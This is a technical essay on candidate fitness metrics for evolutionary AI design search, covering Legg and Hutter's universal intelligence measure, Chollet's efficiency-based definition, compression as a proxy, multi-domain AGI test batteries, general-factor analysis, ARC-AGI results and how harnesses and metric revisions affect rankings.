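An archive changes which designs become parents, but engineers still need a score that shows whether a design is good. They have no agreed score for general intelligence. Experts have proposed dozens of verbal definitions, but a search can't use those to rank candidates. Shane Legg, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite for the idea of evolving AI on a smooth landscape of intelligence tests, had already tried to define intelligence mathematically.

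In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of that definition a symbol.

### The formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Almost any task fits this pattern, because the environment can contain the rules of a game or a puzzle and pay out reward for success. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is

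Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that picks an action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program for the environment |
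| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and the reward halves each turn. An agent that always alternates gets the maximum total reward, one that repeats itself gets nothing, and one that acts at random gets half the maximum on average. The formula adds up the agent's results across every environment in E, giving simpler environments more weight.

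The weights can't all be equal, because E is infinite and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring simple patterns, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do so too. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment with a 30-bit program counts for about a billionth as much as one with a program of length zero would.

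Legg and Hutter argue, without calculating any scores, that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores low because it can play only chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Remembering more of the past raises the score again, and so does planning ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

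No computer can calculate Υ or run AIXI. The infinite sum is one obstacle, and K is another, even for a single environment. To show that K is exactly 500, a researcher who has found a 500-bit program for an environment would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always identify which. The researcher therefore knows that K is at most 500 but can't in general find its exact value.

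### One bit can reverse a ranking

The length of a program also depends on the language. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents with these invented rewards:

| Environment | Agent P | Agent Q | K in language 1 | K in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |

In language 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent P scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and agent Q scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.588, so Q is more intelligent. In language 2, environments B and C each take one more bit to describe, so their weights halve. P now scores 0.488 and Q 0.419, so P is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

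Mathematicians usually ignore this dependence on language, because a program in one language will run in another once a translator is added. Switching languages therefore changes K by no more than the length of the translator, which matters little for a rough estimate of a long file's complexity. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is an exponent, so switching languages with a 100-bit translator (about a dozen characters of text) can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about 10³⁰.

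Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of language puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. They also prove that some choice puts AIXI near the bottom.

The second proof uses an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it is any other. This environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, and all the others share the remaining 0.1%. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. These weights are not very exotic, since adding ten bits to the program of every other environment shrinks its weight about a thousandfold.

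Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They acknowledge that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by working out which languages can be imitated by the shortest programs written in other languages, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to some standard language doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

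Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, especially if agents can practise on sample environments before the test. But their expectation applies less to an evolutionary search, where the candidates are usually far from AIXI and differ by one small change. The search would also adapt its population to whichever language the engineer chose.

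### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, show why treating all problems alike does not avoid this choice. Suppose a program is given some examples and must then answer three new yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible sets of right answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the examples were, every program gets 1.5 questions right on average. Similarly, evolution finds good designs no faster than random search when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of designs, provided neither method tests the same design twice.

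A measure of general intelligence therefore has to favour some problems over others, or every agent will tie. The theorems don't rule out general intelligence or show that all learning methods are equally good in practice, although people sometimes read them that way. Nearly all of the problems in the average have no pattern to learn. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of 100 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one in 1,000 can come from a program shorter than 90 bits. The problems that people care about are mostly exceptions, and one agent can easily be better than another at all of them and worse only on problems that never arise.

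Legg and Hutter's weights get around the theorems by favouring environments with short programs. This adds the assumption that those are the right environments to favour. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor seems to us a sensible default when little is known about the tasks ahead. But an engineer who wants an AI that can run a laboratory knows a good deal about its tasks, and the formula doesn't use that knowledge.

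### A version that a computer can run

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a working test. The test generates environments as programs made of random bits, runs the agent in each and averages the rewards. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a given program. Shorter programs therefore turn up more often, in roughly the proportion the formula requires, so the test doesn't need to calculate K.

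The environments are programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. On each turn, the environment's program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The tester discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in one turn, which removes programs that never stop but also some that are just slow. Each program runs once with its rewards as written and once with their signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

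Legg and Veness compared six agents. After 100,000 turns per environment, they finished in this order:

| Place | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0) but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Learns the value of each action after each observation |
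| 5 | Freq | Uses each action's average reward and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Picks at random |

Legg and Veness had expected this order, and giving MC-AIXI more time to plan raised its score further. The result also held under small changes to the language, such as using 2, 10 or 20 different values on the tape instead of 5. This is encouraging, but MC-AIXI's first place is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, the agent that maximises the formula by definition, so it should do well on an approximation of the formula. Legg and Veness also tried only one language and small variations of it. They acknowledge the language problem and that no experiment can prove an intelligence test correct.

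The test has some strengths as a fitness metric. Its score is continuous, so it can register small improvements. The engineer can create new environments for every generation, so candidates can't memorise them. Legg and Veness recommend running the old and new versions of an agent on the same sample of programs to judge whether the new one is better.

Computing time is a serious obstacle. Most agents in the comparison faced 10,000 sampled programs, and at 100,000 turns each that makes a billion actions. A language model that took one second per action would need about 32 years. MC-AIXI was already too slow for the full sample. It was the best of the six agents, but it learns slowly and ranked lower when it had fewer turns, so a search that used short tests would probably have discarded it.

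The environments also bear little resemblance to tasks people want done. Nearly 40% of the programs were ten symbols long or less, and the shortest produced dull environments. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than a simple learning program in random worlds of three to nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. If so, evolving agents in such worlds might produce agents that excel at detecting random patterns.

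They suggest that a more elaborate language could describe three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that realistic environments would have short programs. With an elaborate enough language, the test would become a simulation of the real world, with each challenge as common as it is in life. That would make the score far more relevant, but the engineer would have to build the simulation and, in doing so, make most of the judgements about what matters.

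José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an adaptive version in 2010. Their test gives an agent harder environments when it does well and easier ones when it does badly. The examiner can stop at any time, and a longer test gives a better estimate. Adapting the difficulty would help a search whose candidates improve, because the test would stay neither too easy nor too hard for them. However, two candidates would often face different environments, which makes comparing a parent with its child less precise. The proposal also counts a program's running time as part of its complexity. In Leonid Levin's version, this complexity is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, so a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 10 + 10 = 20. Unlike K, this quantity is computable, because a program that runs for too long can't be the simplest. Finding it can still take a very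 large amount of computation. Legg and Veness report that an earlier test of this kind had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its rewards, regardless of how it gets them. They would call a gigantic table of stored answers intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, because an engineer can make a system skilled at any one task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice.

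Each task contributes

value × skill × average of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen set of tasks. The value is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and the skill is a level the evaluator sets as good enough. The average in the formula runs over the different courses of training that the system might receive, and a course that leaves it short of the required skill adds nothing.

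The three remaining terms compare program lengths. They all start from the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial knowledge already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a share of the program's length.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to write, given the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

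Take three systems that all reach the required skill on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. The numbers are invented:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X knows little at the start | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Y knows half the solution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Z contains the whole solution | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Chollet's measure, X gets three times as much credit as Y for the same skill, and Z gets none. The measure is attractive for evolutionary design because a search can write advice about test questions into an agent's prompt, and the measure would count that advice as prior knowledge and give the agent less credit.

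Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. Suppose a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". If −0.1 is also "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. Chollet takes this as a sign that preparing for an uncertain future requires information that a minimal account of the past leaves out. The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but one could just as easily invent a case in which the short rule succeeds and the nearest-example program fails.

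No one can compute this measure directly either, because every term requires the length of a shortest program, which is the same problem as with K. Those lengths again depend on the language. The measure also depends on people's choice of tasks, task values and required skill levels. Chollet acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

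The definition can still guide an experiment. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. An architecture search that trains every candidate from scratch on the same data comes close to this comparison, as long as the test tasks are new. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues suggest related measures, such as the training time a system needs to reach a score of 0.9. An engineer could rank candidates by training time without finding any shortest programs.

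This works much less well for language models that have already trained on much of the internet, because nobody can measure how much they already know about a supposedly new task. Chollet's answer was a benchmark, later known as ARC-AGI, made of puzzles meant to need only the basic knowledge people are born with.

### Compression as a measure of ability

The remaining candidate for a formula is a model's loss on text, which engineers already calculate every day. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With a technique called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gave probability p takes up about log₂(1/p) bits in the compressed file. The right token takes three bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/8, and one bit if a better model gave it 1/2. The total number of bits is the model's loss on that text in different units.

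The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a replacement for the Turing test in 1999. Predicting the next word of an argument requires grammar, facts and some grasp of the reasoning. When Legg and Hutter surveyed the field in 2007, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, and people could manage about 1. The Hutter Prize, which Hutter launched in 2006, pays for better compression of an extract from Wikipedia, originally 100 megabytes. It counts the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, so nobody can win by hiding the text in the program. That rule also keeps out today's language models, because one with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the original extract.

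Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, ignored model size and tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They measured how well 31 public language models compressed about 330 million characters of recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. They used bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently, and they gave every model the same amount of context. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas.

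That is strong evidence, and it covers models of several architectures from different organisations. Huang and colleagues call the relation "a universal principle", which is a stronger claim than 31 models can support. They left out weakly trained models, the kind an architecture search mostly produces, because their scores were too noisy. They also concentrated on models without later fine-tuning and on tasks with short inputs. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) examined a range of code models in several programming languages and found a logarithmic curve instead of a straight line. The shape makes no difference to a search that uses only the order of the scores, because fewer bits go with higher ability in both cases.

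The spread around the curve matters more. Suppose benchmark scores in a group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.95 with compression, a typical model lies about 4.7 points from the line. A model that compression predicts will lead another by 20 points will almost certainly score higher. If the predicted lead is one point, and the two models' deviations are unrelated, it will score higher only about 56% of the time. Designs trained on identical data probably deviate less than this. But Zhao and colleagues tested a modified attention design whose accuracy was far worse than its loss suggested, so a change in architecture can move a model a long way off the line.

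Compression avoids several of the problems that make benchmarks hard to use for selection. The score has no guessing floor, every token contributes to it, and engineers can replace the text whenever they suspect that models have memorised it. Decompressing the file would also expose information leaks, because the program has to repeat its predictions using only the earlier tokens, and an architecture that relies on later tokens can't do that. An engineer could require every candidate to compress and restore a few paragraphs before accepting its loss as genuine.

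However, compression is not a useful metric for comparing agent programs built around the same frozen model, because they would all get the same score. It also doesn't test whether an agent explores or plans, because compressing data doesn't involve taking actions.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different objection in the comments on the blog post *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011). A reader had asked whether the Hutter Prize was a measure of progress that nobody could game. Goertzel accepted that a humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do very well. But he thought the easiest way to make a small gain was to adjust the statistics of existing compressors, which would bring nobody closer to general intelligence.

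Later events count against part of this. As companies trained larger models to predict text, the models also became better at many other tasks, roughly as supporters of compression had hoped. Goertzel's point about small gains holds up better, and small gains are what an evolutionary search selects. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a difficult piece of reasoning. A design that raises the probability of those tokens from 10% to 90% saves 3.2 bits on each, or 0.0032 bits per token over the whole text. A design that can't do the reasoning, but raises the probability of every correct token by 1% (from 10% to 10.1%, say), saves 0.0144 bits per token. The search would select the second design, because its saving is more than four times as large.

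## Can a set of tests stand in for general intelligence?

Nobody can compute a formula for general intelligence, so most researchers who want to measure it test many abilities and combine the results. Shane Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers set out a plan for such tests in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), nineteen years after Legg and Hutter published their formula. The paper divides the abilities that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need into ten faculties.

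Eight of the ten abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others at once.

Under the plan, the system first attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should check them. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, which gives it a profile of ten percentages.

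The paper profiles imaginary systems because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Even with those tests, the percentage of people a system outperforms would be a poor fitness metric. Most of the small networks in an architecture search would do worse than everyone in the human sample and tie at zero, so the search would need the raw task scores.

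### A score for GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores real systems against that standard. The scoring covers ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

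| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

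An evolutionary search couldn't use this score as it stands. The definition describes tasks and gives examples, not a fixed set of questions. People grade each system by hand and may disagree. If grading took one working day per candidate, one grader would need about seven years to grade the 1,773 candidates of ASI-ARCH.

### Changing the weights changes the winner

Equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and so are the weights within each domain. GPT-5 lost two points for partial success at induction, which is working out a rule from examples, while a system that couldn't plan at all would lose only one.

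Two invented candidates and two tests show what this does to selection:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test | 80 | 55 | A |
| Memory test | 40 | 60 | B |
| Average, equal weights | 60.0 | 57.5 | A |
| Average, 40% reasoning and 60% memory | 56.0 | 58.0 | B |
| Geometric mean | 56.6 | 57.4 | B |
| Minimum | 40 | 55 | B |

A wins on a weighted average if reasoning counts for more than 44% of the total, and B wins if it counts for less. The marking scale can also change the winner. If the examiner marks the reasoning test out of 50 instead of 100, A's plain average falls to 40 and B's to 43.75, so B wins even though neither candidate has changed.

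The geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two scores) doesn't have that problem. Halving everyone's reasoning marks lowers both results by the same factor and leaves the order alone. It also penalises lopsided candidates, which appeals to anyone who thinks that general intelligence means having no serious weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes this case with a family of averages:

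M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the s values are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

However, a single zero score makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny constant, but that constant largely determines the result. For GPT-5's profile in the table above, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%. (Fourati gives 16%, from a slightly different profile.) Replacing it with 1% of full marks gives 39%.

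In a search, this would reward the wrong improvements. Suppose a child of GPT-5 answers one memory question in 100, perhaps by luck. With the constant at a millionth, its geometric mean rises from 15% to 39%. A child that raised reasoning from 70% to 100% would gain only about half a percentage point. The ordinary average has the opposite fault, since the lucky memory answer adds only 0.1 points, which would do little to steer the search toward improving memory. The minimum stays at zero until memory improves, regardless of gains in other abilities.

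If 100 designs had unrelated scores on ten measures, keeping the whole Pareto front instead of combining the scores would retain about 94 of them, leaving almost no selection. A more workable rule is to require a modest minimum score in each domain and rank the designs that meet it by their weighted average. Engineers still have to choose the minimum scores and the weights.

### One factor behind many scores

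If scores on all the tests rose and fell together, the weight given to each test would hardly matter. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Statisticians estimate such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, usually 40 to 60%.

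Language models show the same pattern more strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

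Part of the general factor's share of the variation comes from comparing old models with new ones, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. It also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a more varied set, the general factor accounted for only about half the variation.

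Krakauer argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024. But three factors can reproduce the scores of any four models exactly, so the largest must have a share of at least a third even if the scores are random. Krakauer accepts that the samples are too small to be conclusive.

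He also reports that, with the general factor removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs that the factor had hidden, but the arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and with five benchmarks that makes the average correlation about −0.25. The more interesting result is that some pairs stay positive, including competition mathematics with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with programming.

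### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a general factor from incomplete data, since few models have taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which borrows from the scoring of school exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

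expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the known scores together. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method can compare models that have no test in common. Epoch AI gives Chollet's ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, as examples of benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. The formula gives about 140 for a model that has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%, and about 150 for a model that has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%.

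The slope also shows at which capability levels a test is useful. Near a capability of 145, a five-point error in an ARC-AGI score shifts the capability estimate by about one index point, while the same error on WeirdML shifts it by 2.5. But a model with a capability of 120 should score about 0.5% on ARC-AGI and 12% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML could distinguish it from weaker models.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The institute rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known faulty questions. It also uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking time. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it favours models tested in many settings.

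This approach is attractive for evolutionary search because the test weights come from the data. The engineer still influences them by choosing the tests, since adding ten programming benchmarks would pull the general factor towards programming. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which a small experimental network would seldom achieve on tests made for leading models, so an engineer would have to build a similar index from easier tests.

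### Correlated in people, unrelated in machines

People with large vocabularies usually reason well too, because both abilities depend on the same brain and education, but a dictionary program has a larger vocabulary and can't reason at all. In the comments below Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 post, Goertzel says that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, while the programs that solved them reasonably well at the time had none of them.

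Modern language models are less extreme, but their scores also reflect what their makers worked on. After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found a second factor that was only borderline significant. It separated models that are good at acting on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the reverse profile. The analyst named it "Claudiness" because the top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

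Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and the scores rise together because companies pay to improve each of them. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds, though Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one.

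The correlations above describe finished models from different companies, but a search chooses between children that differ from their parents by one edit. Suppose there are 100 possible edits. Five raise every ability by 1 point, 20 raise only the tested abilities by 2 points, and the rest do nothing. If the search tries all 100 and keeps the 20 with the highest test scores, it keeps none of the five that improve general ability. This would happen even if test scores correlated at 0.9 with untested abilities across existing models.

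A broad set of tests gives some protection against edits that improve only a narrow skill. An edit that raises one of 59 scores by 2 points adds only 0.03 to the average, far less than an edit that raises all of them by 1 point. The protection is much weaker when the tests share a weakness. If most of them are multiple-choice, an edit that improves guessing between four options will raise most of the scores together.

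### ARC-AGI

Goertzel thought the most promising way around this was to give systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and measure how well they learned them. ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt at something similar. Chollet designed it to fit his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third version consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player must discover the controls and the goal.

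| Version | Released | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 75.7% (o3, December 2024); 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 18% (GPT-5 Pro, 2025); 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

Most of these figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. It gives the starting score for the third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) and the July score in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The GPT-5 Pro figure is in Fourati's paper, and Google reported the 77.1% figure.

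The best score took five years to reach about three quarters on the first version and less than one year on the second. On the third, it went from almost nothing to well over half in under six months, although people could solve every game from the start. (The third version also marks systems down for using more moves than people do, so 62.7% is not the share of games won.)

High scores on one version didn't carry over to the next. o3 scored 75.7% on the first version, but GPT-5 Pro later scored only about 18% on the second, which has slightly harder puzzles of the same kind. A search that selected for scores on the first version might therefore have produced systems that were good only at those particular puzzles. Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on the second version were close to the 24% it gets on his own measure, and he treats this as evidence for the measure. But the two percentages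 are on unrelated scales, so the match is probably a coincidence.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra received both of its scores on September 3, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves, and manages how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

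Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test the whole system, including its tools, because people will use it that way and because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model would become more intelligent when someone improved its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

A search over model architectures should use the Standard harness, or any other that stays the same for every candidate. Otherwise a gain of 37 points could come from software that has nothing to do with the architecture. A fixed harness can still favor some designs. A design with its own long-term memory might do well on a long game without help, while one that depends on good context management might score worse than it would in use. Engineers can check for this by testing the finalists with a harness adapted to each.

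A search over agent programs, by contrast, keeps the model fixed and evolves the harness. The 99.9% is a legitimate result for that kind of search, and the gap between the two scores measures how much the harness contributed. A score of 99.9% is also near the test's maximum, so a later search could not use the test to select better programs.

Neither score would be much use for most architecture searches. The strongest models initially scored 0.5% on this test, so networks with 20 million parameters would almost certainly all score zero.

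### When a partial intelligence loses every test

Goertzel and Wigmore gave a reason to expect trouble from any test of partial progress. Their argument has three steps:

1. Human-level intelligence depends on several components that work together. For illustration, they suppose there are ten. A system with all ten is as capable as a person, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six can hardly do anything.
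2. For any single task, somebody can write a specialised program that is simpler than the six-component system and does the task better. A component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone.
3. Specialised programs will therefore beat the partly built general intelligence on every test, and its scores won't show how close it is to completion.

The post concludes that developers shouldn't worry much about unimpressive intermediate results. Developers can keep working on a system despite such results, but an evolutionary search selects only on scores. It would discard the six-component system and breed from the specialised programs, so the metric would be deceptive, steering the search away from general intelligence.

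As a rough illustration, suppose a system lacks four components and there are 100 possible additions to choose from. If each right addition raises the score, a search that tries one at random each time needs about 208 attempts on average to find all four (25 + 33 + 50 + 100). If only the complete set raises the score, the search has to find the right set of four among about 3.9 million.

Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved nothing, and the argument depends heavily on its second step. Language models are the best evidence against that step. The best scores on every major benchmark Krakauer examined rose from 2020 to 2025. A best score can never fall, so the direction proves little, but the size of the rise is hard to dismiss. Across the models in his data, the trend was a gain of about 9 points a year on a general-knowledge exam and 34 on competition mathematics. Epoch AI also notes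 that models trained simply to predict web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

GPT-4 scored above zero in only six of the ten domains on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, yet it beat specialised competitors on many of their own tasks. The comparison is loose, because an ability that a test can detect isn't the same thing as a component in a design, but GPT-4's results still refute the claim that a partial general intelligence must lose every test.

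Some improvements may still arrive only when several parts are in place. Engineers built language models by training one kind of network on more data with more computation, rather than adding one component after another, and the network's abilities grew together. That is evidence that abilities improve smoothly as models get larger, but an architecture search has to move between different designs, where progress could be much less smooth. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, might need such a change in design.

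Goertzel also predicted that most systems would do very badly on unannounced tasks until they reached a critical level of completeness, and then improve suddenly. The ARC-AGI results partly fit this prediction. Scores stayed near zero for years on the first version and for only a few months on the third, but the models improved steadily on other tests throughout, which a system missing a vital component should not have done.

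People also chose to continue this line of research before its scores justified it. In 2019, GPT-2, without extra training for either task, was much worse than specialised systems at summarising articles and answering factual questions. OpenAI built a larger version anyway. A search that ranked the programs of 2019 by those two tests would have dropped GPT-2 and kept the specialised systems.

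## Can the metric be revised while the search is running?

A fixed metric can stop being useful long before a search ends, because successful candidates reach the test's ceiling, as the leading models did on FrontierMath Tier 4. Alex Iacob, who helped design a search that replaces its own evaluators, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that "the efficacy of the test becomes a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". Engineers may also discover a broken question or an exploit halfway through a run. Changing the metric at that point is easy, but the scores already in the archive come from the old one.

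### Comparing old scores with new ones

Suppose a test has 200 questions and the best agents now answer nearly all of the easier half. The engineer retires those 100 questions and adds 100 harder ones, so the old and new tests share the other 100. The results here are invented:

| Agent | Retired questions | Shared questions | New questions | Score on the test it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 80 | – | 87% |
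| B | 90 | 70 | – | 80% |
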